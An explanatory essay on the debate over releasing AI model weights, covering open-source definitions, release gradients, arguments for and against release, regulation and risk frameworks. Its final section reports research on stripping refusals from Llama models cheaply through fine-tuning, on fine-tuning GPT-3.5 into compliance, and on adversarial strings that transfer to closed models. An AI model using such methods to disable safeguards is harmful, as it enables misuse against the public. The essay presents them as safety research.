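# Does Releasing AI Model Weights Make AI Safer?

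## What open weights are, and who says releasing them makes AI safer

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, so anyone can download and run it. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and they determine what output it produces from a given input. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private, so people can use these closed models only through a website, an app or a programming interface (API) that the developer controls.

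Some researchers, executives and investors argue that publishing weights makes AI safer because outsiders can inspect the models, defenders can use them, and no small group controls the technology. Critics reply that a developer cannot take back a release, and that the danger grows as models become more capable. Both camps use the word "open" loosely, and the effects of a release depend a good deal on what the developer released.

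### What a downloader can do

Muse Spark Open, which Facebook's owner Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion weights. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), two Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them can hold the whole model. Three years earlier, Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) described hardware as a barrier because consumer machines were unlikely to run large, powerful models.

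Someone using a closed model sends it text and gets text back. The developer can log and filter the exchange, limit how many requests a user makes, and close the user's account. In addition to these safeguards around the model, developers train safeguards into the model itself, mainly by teaching it to refuse dangerous requests.

Someone who downloads a model can run it on a private computer, where nobody logs what it does and filters run only if the person operating it installs them. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples to change its behaviour. A hospital might do this to teach a model its own record-keeping, but the same procedure can remove the model's refusals. Some developers also sell fine-tuning of closed models, but they can see the examples and turn a customer away.

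Having the weights also lets a researcher record the activity of internal components while the model answers, switch some of them off, and see what changes. The developer can't correct or withdraw a copy that someone has downloaded, though it could do either to a closed model for every user at once.

### Open weights and open-source AI

Meta long called its Llama models "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, disagrees. Its definition of open-source AI, published in 2024, demands four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable, a developer must publish three things:

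- the parameters, which include the weights
- the complete code used to train and run the system
- information about the training data, detailed enough that a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system

Under the Open Source Initiative's *THE open source ai definition 1.0*, a developer can keep training data private if it cannot legally share them, as with medical records, but it must then describe them in detail. Few prominent models qualify. The definition's FAQ lists five models or families that passed when volunteers tested the definition, including Pythia, from the research collective EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the institute AI2. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because of missing components, restrictive legal terms or both.

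Llama's licence is a good example of restrictive terms. Under Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025), a company whose products had more than 700 million users in the month before the release must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. Every user must follow Meta's list of acceptable uses. If a user breaks the agreement, Meta can end it, and the user must then delete the model. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also withholds the rights to any multimodal Llama 4 models (those that handle images or other media as well as text) from individuals and companies based in the EU. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* argues that the earlier Llama 3 licences fail even the older software definition, because they discriminate between users and restrict what people may do.

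A permissive licence does not by itself make a model fully open. In August 2026 Meta released a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). Users can alter it freely. But they do not get everything that went into making it (Griffin and Wagner, 2026, *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*).

The missing code and data information matters for any claim about scrutiny. That claim relies on a comparison with software, where a programmer can read the source code, find the faulty line and rewrite it. Weights can't be read this way. The Open Source Initiative points out that humans wrote the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used open-source operating system, in code that other humans can study, whereas a language model picks up its behaviour in training, often in ways its makers cannot explain.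 An outsider with only the weights can test a model thoroughly and probe its internals, but will struggle to learn why it behaves as it does, whether someone planted harmful material in its training data, or whether a good test score just means that the model had seen the answers. The case for scrutiny is therefore strongest for fully open-source models, and most of the models people argue about are not fully open source.

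The definition also neither requires nor prevents responsible development, so the label "open source" describes what users are free to do with a model but doesn't indicate how dangerous it is.

### The steps between closed and open

Irene Solaiman arranged developers' release options on a gradient with six levels. She is a researcher at Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts open-weight models.

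| Level | What outsiders get | Solaiman's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Only what the developer chooses to show | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system over a period of months | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A page or app for typing requests | ChatGPT, Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Access from their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
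| Downloadable | The weights, but not every component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | GPT-J, BLOOM |

Moving down the table makes outside audits and research easier but risks harder to control. Solaiman favored neither closed nor open development. She thought closed development concentrated power in a few rich companies, and that open development without ethical care could spread harm.

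Structured access is meant to provide some of the benefits of both releasing weights and withholding them. The developer keeps the weights and lets people, such as vetted researchers, study the model through an API. The developer can track what they do, and they are unlikely to obtain a modified copy of the model. The drawback is that the developer still decides who gets access.

Solaiman was doubtful about the compromise of letting only approved people download the weights. Researchers share files with colleagues, and a developer cannot watch them all. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened.

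### The case for release, as its supporters make it

Yann LeCun is the most eminent scientist who argues that releasing weights makes AI safer. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks, and was Meta's chief AI scientist from 2018 to 2025. In October 2023 he warned on the social network X that if regulation killed open-source AI, a handful of American and Chinese companies would control what people see and learn. He also signed a public statement, organised by the Mozilla Foundation, that presented openness as a remedy for AI's dangers.

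LeCun took the same position in his keynote at the UN's Open Source Week in June 2026. He argued that AI assistants will soon supply most of what people read and hear and that every assistant has biases, so a democracy needs many assistants, just as it needs a varied press. He also compared restricting AI on security grounds to restricting the printing press in the 15th century, according to the transcript in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026).

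In the conversation afterwards, recorded in the United Nations transcript, LeCun said that an AI system that can find weaknesses in computer networks can also help their owners fix them, and that the defenders are "certainly" faster, smarter or more numerous than the attackers. He thinks a recipe for a biological weapon is relatively easy to get, but building the weapon is extremely hard. He conceded that users can always find a way around the refusals of today's language models, but he was not much worried because he thinks these models "rarely, almost never" provide information that a library lacks. He said his friend Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, fears misuse far more, including misuse by the companies that build AI. LeCun's answer to that fear was again open platforms.

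Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the fullest statement of the safety case in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that open models should have fewer accidents because many people can examine them, and he pointed to the security record of open-source software. He also argued that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can keep small groups of criminals from misusing them, because they can run the models on more computers. He doubted that secrecy would stop hostile states, since a spy can carry a model away on a thumb drive.

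Zuckerberg gave his commercial reasons in the same letter. Meta does not make its money by selling access to models, so it loses less money by giving them away than OpenAI would. If other companies build their tools around Llama, Llama gets better and cheaper to run, and Meta avoids depending on a rival's platform as it has depended on Apple's phones. Meta therefore had reason to publish weights whether or not the safety argument was right.

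The investor Marc Andreessen went further in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wanted no regulatory barriers to open-source AI, and proposed that governments and companies use AI to defend against criminal uses of it. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), invests in AI start-ups, including the French open-weight developer Mistral. He has allied himself with effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022 and whose supporters see faster technological growth as a good in itself. Its writers, such as the physicist Guillaume Verdon, tend to regard central control of AI as a greater threat than AI itself.

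All of this comes down to three claims:

1. Public inspection finds and fixes flaws faster than private inspection does. This is the many-eyes argument.
2. Wide access keeps defenders at least as well equipped as attackers, a claim that goes by the name of defensive parity.
3. Spreading the technology stops any company or government from using it to gain unchecked power.

The three claims concern different dangers (faulty models, hostile users and owners with too much power), so someone could accept one and reject the other two. The people making these claims also have very different views of AI. LeCun is relaxed about release largely because he thinks language models are "not that smart". Zuckerberg wants everyone to have AI because he expects it to surpass humans within a few years. If models become much more capable, LeCun's argument about misuse loses its main premise, while Zuckerberg's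 depends on whether the balance of forces holds.

### How the positions have shifted

OpenAI made a similar argument before Meta did. When Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded it as a non-profit in December 2015, they promised to encourage its researchers to publish. Musk and Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that the best protection against misuse was for as many people as possible to have AI.

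OpenAI's first well-known retreat from openness came in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that it considered too easy to abuse to release in full right away. It released four sizes of the model over nine months, ending with the largest, while its staff and outside partners studied the risks. In 2020 it offered the successor, GPT-3, only through an API. By the time of GPT-4, in March 2023, the company was withholding even the model's size and training methods, citing competition and safety. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told *The Verge* that the original policy of openness had been a mistake. Other developers also became less open. Solaiman found that after GPT-2 developers limited access to their language models more often, especially when the models were large and the developers were big companies.

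Meta went in the opposite direction, at first by accident. In February 2023 it offered the original LLaMA to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on the message board 4chan. Solaiman had called this kind of gated download unreliable the same month. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, asked Zuckerberg in a letter how Meta had assessed the risks of fraud, malware and harassment before distributing the model with so little protection. Meta responded by releasing Llama 2 in July 2023 for anyone to download, with commercial use allowed, and the much larger Llama 3.1 a year later, on the day Zuckerberg published his own letter.

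Zuckerberg's commitment to releasing weights always had a limit. In April 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop publishing them if a model's abilities became qualitatively different and release no longer seemed responsible. In July 2025, writing about superintelligence, he said that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, read this as a possible retreat. Meta did retreat over the following year, when, according to Griffin and Wagner, it put its effort into models that it could keep proprietary and charge for.

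In August 2025, just as Meta was pulling back, OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI did not release the weights of its flagship models, and a year later Griffin and Wagner still grouped it with Anthropic as a company more focused on controlling access.

Meta returned to open weights in August 2026. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg called "balance of power" the foundation of safety and rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. The same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights, few enough to run on a home computer with a single graphics card. On 15 October it released Muse Spark Open under its own licence, with limited commercial terms. Meta had given Muse Spark Open extra safety training because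 the weights would be public, and said the model met the release thresholds in its own framework. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta's independent board is to have the power to approve such criteria and to review whether releases meet them.

LeCun has attached no such conditions. He left Meta in 2025 and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, according to his speaker page for ECCV (2026), a computer vision conference. He is promoting Project Tapestry, in which institutions around the world would train one open model together by exchanging weights without sharing their data. He told the UN audience that he had tried to interest Meta's leadership in the idea, but that it "didn't quite fly".

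## The arguments on both sides, and where each is weak

### Public inspection

The many-eyes argument comes from software. In his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He called this Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. Opening a product to inspection makes it safer only if competent people look for flaws, recognise them and know how to fix them, and if the fixes reach users.

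Sometimes nobody checks public code for flaws. Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, let strangers read passwords and keys out of a server's memory. OpenSSL encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites, but the project had little money and very few staff. The faulty code was public for two years before researchers at Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found the bug in 2014.

It is harder to say which side the xz case of 2024 supports. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping to maintain xz Utils, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux, and then hid a backdoor in it. Open collaboration let the attacker in, but it also let an outsider catch the attack. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking half a second too long and could trace the delay because the files were public. He was lucky to find the backdoor before most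 Linux users had installed it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the comparison with software and has called open source a "red herring" because language models are opaque (Fortune, 2025). That goes too far, since people can learn a good deal from weights without being able to read them. In 2023 researchers used two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to compute strings of characters that make a model obey requests it would normally refuse. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) counts this as a danger of release, because open models exposed weaknesses in closed ones. But outsiders also found a serious flaw and made it public, as Linus's Law predicts.

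Seger's report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, is the most detailed case against releasing very capable models. But it grants that outside inspection is valuable for complex problems, such as abilities that nobody notices until months after release or that appear only after fine-tuning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) gave a reason to want outsiders in particular, which is that developers get less objective feedback on safety than on performance, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety.

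The argument is much weaker on fixing the problems people find. Weights contain no faulty line of code to rewrite, and further training often suppresses bad behaviour only partly. Outsiders can rarely look for the cause in the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires.

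A safety fix for a released model works only on the copies people update. Software users often neglect updates, and Seger and colleagues point out that model users have an extra reason to neglect them. A software patch protects the person who installs it, but a safety update to a model usually removes something the model could do. Someone who downloaded a model to write malware will keep the old copy. So outsiders' findings about a released model mostly improve the next model.

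### Attackers and defenders

In July 2026 a large group of technology companies restated the case for defensive parity in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that open weights give many more people access to such models. They concede that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace.

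The step that needs defending is that defenders gain more from wide access than attackers do. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, whose analysis Seger and colleagues adopt, proposed five questions for deciding who gains from a publication:

- Would attackers or defenders have obtained the knowledge anyway?
- How well can each side understand and apply it?
- How many more people will work on defences as a result?
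- Does an effective fix exist?
- How hard is it to get the fix to everyone who needs it?

Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers would probably have found the flaw themselves, a patch normally closes it completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively expected publication to favour attackers more as AI models grew more capable, because fixes for AI misuse are worse and harder to spread.

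The test also gives different results for different uses of the same model. Suppose an open model is good at finding holes in software. If a browser maker runs it before release and repairs what it finds, an attacker with the same model will find those holes already fixed. A hospital with old equipment that nobody updates benefits much less from the browser maker's repairs, and an attacker may have months to break in. Zuckerberg's answer is that large institutions can run the models on more computers than criminals can. That helps if finding a hole takes a long search, but much less if, as Seger and colleagues warn, one critical hole and a few runs of the model are enough.

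Cybersecurity defenders have a real complaint about closed models, which sometimes obstruct their legitimate work. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, describes researchers' frustration with automatic filters that hand such work to a weaker model. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, gives an example from the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026. A closed model refused to analyse the attack logs, so the company used an open one. Ng adds that running the open model on its own machines let Hugging Face keep the logs and stolen credentials private.

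Developers can partly address this without publishing weights. OpenAI and Anthropic let organisations register for access to the models that are best at exploiting security holes, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But a company that has not registered before an attack may have to wait for approval during it, and some victims will not want to send their secrets to a supplier.

Biology is the hardest case for defensive parity. In a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, Amodei worried that capable models could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials. He wrote that the defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid vaccines. LeCun replied that building a biological weapon is extremely hard whatever help a model gives. He may be right that models add little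 to the attack, but his reply gives no reason to think that wide access would help defenders keep up if models added a lot.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of open ones, which gives society warning and time to prepare. Mozilla put the lag at about four months in September 2026. Four months is long enough to repair a lot of software, and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, delayed publishing the model's weights because of cybersecurity risk. But it is far too short to develop, make and distribute a vaccine.

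### Who ends up with the power

Elizabeth Seger, the GovAI report's lead author, now works at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), she told *MIT Technology Review* in October 2026 that the clearest argument for releasing models openly is that it prevents a mass concentration of power and treats the technology as a public good. People who worry about AI's dangers have long feared such a concentration too. Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI*, for the Future of Life Institute, that it is justified to fear letting a few people build human-level AI and choose its values.

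The worry about concentration has some basis. Hrant Kostanyan, who works for the open-weight developer Reflection, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) that three providers handle roughly 88% of US enterprises' use of AI through APIs. That figure presumably leaves out companies that run downloaded models on their own machines. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, estimates in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026) that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the money.

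The usual reply is that a powerful AI developer needs more than weights. Seger and colleagues estimated that training the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while running it on a 750-word prompt cost at most six cents. The most advanced models of the day cost $10 million to $100 million to train. Publishing weights therefore lets many people use and adapt a model, but few can afford to build the next one. The original developer may even gain influence, because it can add outsiders' improvements to its own products and hire people who already know its tools.

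The GovAI report separates four things that people mean by "democratising" AI: widening who develops it, who uses it, who profits from it, and who makes decisions about it. Releasing weights does most for development and least for decisions. When Meta turned towards proprietary models, for example, Llama's users had no say, but they kept the copies they had downloaded. Critics are alarmed that nobody can recall released weights, but this also makes open weights a check on their developer.

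Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* presents open weights as a tool for activists against authoritarian states, and they may well be useful for that. But Amodei most fears that an authoritarian state will secretly train a powerful model for its army and security police, and publishing weights would do little to prevent that. Amodei would rather restrict such states' supply of advanced chips.

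Bostrom's 2017 paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, discusses a danger that both camps tend to skip. He wrote about AI at or above human level, and mostly about sharing science and source code. He asked how sharing affects two problems: getting an AI to do what its developers intend, and getting whoever controls it to use it for the common good.

Sharing narrows the gap between competitors because it gives everyone the same methods. Suppose a team finishes an AI but needs six more months to build and test its controls. With a year's lead, the team can wait and still be ahead, but if its lead is only a month, waiting means losing it, possibly to someone less careful. The more competitors there are, the more likely at least one will go ahead without the controls. The same pressure discourages any safety measure that makes an AI slower or less capable.

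A close race makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits, as supporters of release hope. If everyone has the same methods, computing power matters more, and Bostrom expected that to favour people and states that are already rich and powerful. But if the last step were one clever idea, sharing everything else would make it easier for a small group to take it first. He also doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check, since AIs built from the same template may all have the same flaw. The same objection applies to Zuckerberg's "balance of power" if half the world runs variants of one model.

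Bostrom tentatively concluded that, on balance, a closer race was bad for safety and outside participation was good for it. These conclusions apply only partly to releasing weights, because a finished model gives a rival a strong starting point but doesn't show the rival how the developer trained it.

Bostrom also found a trade-off between keeping the final race from becoming closer and preventing monopoly. A developer could publish while models are weak and stop when they become dangerous, which would give the public the early benefits without making the final race closer. But a promise to publish doesn't protect against monopoly if the developer can drop it at the critical moment. Zuckerberg has always kept the right to stop publishing, which makes his policy safer with respect to the race but less reassuring about monopoly.

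### Do safety rules serve the incumbents?

Many supporters of release suspect that calls for safety rules are an attempt at regulatory capture, in which established companies shape regulation to keep out competitors. Ng says that closed developers are stoking fear and lobbying to hold back open rivals. IESE's *The Open-Source AI Debate Pits Tech Leaders Against Each Other* argues more carefully that, whether or not the safety concerns are valid, requiring licences for powerful models would favour large companies over start-ups, especially start-ups that want to share their models freely.

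One test of these arguments is California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. In its final form, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, secure the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down, hire outside auditors, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms" such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

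Open developers objected most to the shutdown switch and to being held responsible for other people's modifications. They read the early text as requiring them to shut down copies they no longer held. Wiener narrowed the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control, and made anyone who spent $10 million or more fine-tuning a model responsible for the result. In August 2024 he also dropped a proposed new regulator and the criminal penalties for lying to it, and limited the state's power to sue before harm occurred. Several of those changes followed suggestions from Anthropic.

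Most incumbents opposed the bill, which weakens the argument that it would have favored them. Google, OpenAI and Meta were against it, as were the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. LeCun and Ng also opposed it. Bengio and Elon Musk supported it, and Amodei wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost when a smaller model used in a risky setting could be just as dangerous.

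The line-up counts against the simple story of capture, but the bill would still have weighed more heavily on open developers. OpenAI could have watched for misuse and blocked it, whereas Meta would have had to judge before release what strangers might do with a model after cheap fine-tuning. Start-ups that relied on Llama would also have suffered if Meta had stopped publishing. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that open developers will face this disadvantage under any rule that assumes they keep control of their models. That is true, but this lack of control is also why critics consider open models riskier, so the unequal burden is not by itself evidence of capture.

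### Huang against Amodei

The charge of self-interest returned in July 2026, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American systems. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared the industry letter in his first post on X, when it had 25 signatories (Lichtenberg (2026)). Microsoft eventually counted more than 270 signatories. Google and OpenAI signed, and Anthropic became the most prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

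Amodei replied three days later that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agreed that they widen access and strengthen competition. But he rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. He wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

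Huang had earlier attacked what he saw as Anthropic's secrecy. "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic fires back at Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. Anthropic answered that Amodei had asked for a national transparency standard that would bind his own company too. Outside testing would partly meet Huang's objection, but in practice it would favor closed models, because a developer whose closed model fails a test can add filters and try again, and filters are no use on a model that people download.

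Amodei and Huang both have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) explains that Anthropic sells access to models that only it holds, while Nvidia gains from every new model that needs chips. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was worth $965 billion in May 2026 and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The two men also disagree about selling advanced chips to China. Amodei compared it to supplying North Korea with nuclear weapons, while Huang, whose company makes the chips, defends it (Hong). Zuckerberg's interests don't fully match either man's. Platformer observed that the export controls he favours would hold back Meta's Chinese open-weight rivals.

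Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complained that self-interest on all sides had kept the debate shallow. Self-interest is a reason to discount executives' unsupported claims, but it doesn't show which side is right. Krikorian finds it notable that the loudest safety arguments came when models became cheap. Yet he also dates the fight to 2023, when Amodei told Congress that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path", well before Kimi K3 threatened other companies' prices.

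### The case against release

Yoshua Bengio has long supported open-source software, but he objects to releasing AI that approaches or exceeds human ability. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he rejects the idea that publishing such a system would make it safe. A company that releases it by mistake cannot correct the mistake, and people who never agreed to the risk must live with it. He therefore thinks democratic governments should decide whether to release it. CFG, a European think tank, points out that developers currently make this decision solely on their own judgement, with no shared standards.

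Krikorian has the best reply to the point about irreversibility. He argues that a developer can cut off only its own customers, and that the people Amodei fears were never going to be customers. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Moonshot, which makes Kimi, are mostly beyond the US government's reach, and Hugging Face already hosts two million open models. This is a strong reason not to expect much from one country's restrictions, but a weaker reason to publish the next, more capable model, because criminals do sometimes use commercial services and even a few months' lead has some value. Amodei accepts the practical difficulty and says that testing would have to be global and include China.

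AI Frontiers would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when there is confident evidence of unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the critics. That rule is sensible for most technologies, since a regulator can recall a product that turns out to be dangerous. With open weights, a regulator may get that evidence only when it is too late to act. But a regulator who demands proof of safety will probably never approve anything, because nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is safe.

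Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, goes further than Bengio. He argues that nothing can make open weights safe, because anyone can strip out the safety training, add back whatever knowledge the developer removed, and connect the model to new tools. A developer who releases the weights is therefore releasing everything people will ever get the model to do. Llama 3.1 itself did not alarm him, but he was dismayed, he wrote in *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, that Zuckerberg seemed determined to keep releasing models "no matter the situation". He would have approved if Zuckerberg had set a reasonable limit, even a distant one.

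The strongest reply builds on that concession. A model whose safeguards are easy to remove is dangerous only if it can do something dangerous without them, so a model that "cannot be made safe" may still be safe to release. Mowshowitz's reading of Zuckerberg also looks too harsh in hindsight, given the limit Zuckerberg had set three months earlier and the release thresholds Meta has since adopted. But it is unclear whether Meta would obey those thresholds at a large commercial cost, and Mowshowitz's argument still applies to any model above them.

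The GovAI report accepts that most open-source development has done more good than harm, and argues only that some future models will be too dangerous to publish, "at least initially". Besides staged release and structured access, it proposes giving outside auditors access before release and paying members of the public to report failures. OpenAI tried paying the public for reports on ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions, but few contained anything its own testers had not already noticed.

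Seger and colleagues admit that all of these arrangements leave the developer in control of access. A company can choose a friendly auditor, favour researchers who help its business, or hide the features an outsider would need to ask about. The result is "independence by permissions". They suggest having an independent body choose the researchers and making audits compulsory. Without such measures, structured access can replace open weights as a source of research but not as a check on the companies that grant it.

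## Experiments on safeguards and on biological misuse

### What a release adds

How much harm a release does depends on what people could already do without it. A model that can write phishing emails changes little if every closed chatbot will write them too. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for estimating this difference, the marginal risk:

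1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps with the help of open models.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

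They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. On their own, those six could not show that open models had made society less safe, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues then applied the steps to two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. For fake sexual images of real people, they judged it considerable, because anyone can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a phone. Their judgment about software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that stronger models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. That judgment is probably out of date, given that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights in 2026 over cybersecurity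 risk. The framework also doesn't weigh risks against benefits, so it can't determine on its own whether a developer should release a model's weights.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used a similar test when it advised the president in July 2024. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from closed models, from other technology such as search engines, and from open models already released. The agency included the last condition because restrictions work best on unreleased models.

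NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew, but to let developers keep publishing weights in the meantime. The agency recognised that evidence for a restriction might come too late, so it suggested watching closed models for early signs of what open models would later be able to do.

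For one kind of attack, the expected number of successes in a year is the number of attempts, multiplied by the chance that an attempt would succeed if nobody stopped it, and by the share of attempts that defences fail to stop.

| What people can use (all numbers invented) | Attempts | Chance of success | Share missed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI models | 1,000 | 2% | 50% | 10 |
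| Closed models | 1,200 | 3% | 50% | 18 |
| Closed models and earlier open models | 1,400 | 4% | 50% | 28 |
| All of these and the new open model | 1,500 | 4% | 50% | 30 |

The new model adds 20 attacks a year compared with a world without AI, 12 compared with a world that has only closed models, and 2 compared with a world that has the open models people can already download. If defenders also use the new model and the share of attacks they miss falls to 40%, the total drops to 24 a year. That is four fewer than with the earlier open models, but still more than twice as many as without AI.

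*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to do this with real figures. Analysts first use historical frequencies, past incidents and expert reviews to estimate each number for a world without language models. They then estimate how the models change that number. This is much easier for common crimes than for biological attacks, which are so rare that there is little historical data on them.

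Comparing a model with earlier open models makes sense for a government deciding whether to block one release, because blocking it would prevent only those two attacks. But if ten developers each release a model that adds two attacks, the total rises from 28 to 48, even though each model makes little difference by itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, warns that small increases can add up in this way.

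Companies' own rules can make the problem worse. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* says that some of these rules let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. The least careful developer can then set the standard for everyone else. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that most mature safety-critical industries instead judge a system against fixed limits.

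Before releasing Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights, in July 2026, the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab compared it with earlier open models. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes its own safety tests, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to find the most harm the model could do. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add materially to the risk from existing open models. It accepted that having similar abilities to those models was not enough to show this, so it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

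The conclusion is plausible, because attackers had stronger models to choose from. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling scored 63.8% on a test of command-line work, while GLM 5.2, an earlier open model from Z.ai, scored 82.7%. But the comparison shows only that Inkling is about as dangerous as its rivals, without measuring how dangerous they are. The next developer can also include Inkling in the baseline for its own model.

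### Removing safeguards

Experiments on Meta's Llama models have shown that removing a model's refusals is quick and cheap, so anyone estimating the risk of an open model has to assume that attackers will do it. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed nearly all of the model's refusals with one graphics processor and less than $200. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), and the altered version refused 5 (0.6%). The altered model was not noticeably less capable. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 62% to 63%.

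The cost had fallen by the following year, when *Badllama 3* (2024) reported removing the safeguards from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 in 45 minutes for under $2.50, and from a smaller version for under 50 cents. Most users don't need to do this themselves, because one person can alter a model and share the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have published thousands of text models with their safeguards disabled.

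Closed models can also stop refusing harmful requests if the developer lets customers fine-tune them. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. Training on ten examples, costing less than $0.20, made the model comply with nearly any harmful instruction. The researchers warned that attackers could get around a developer's screening of customers' training examples.

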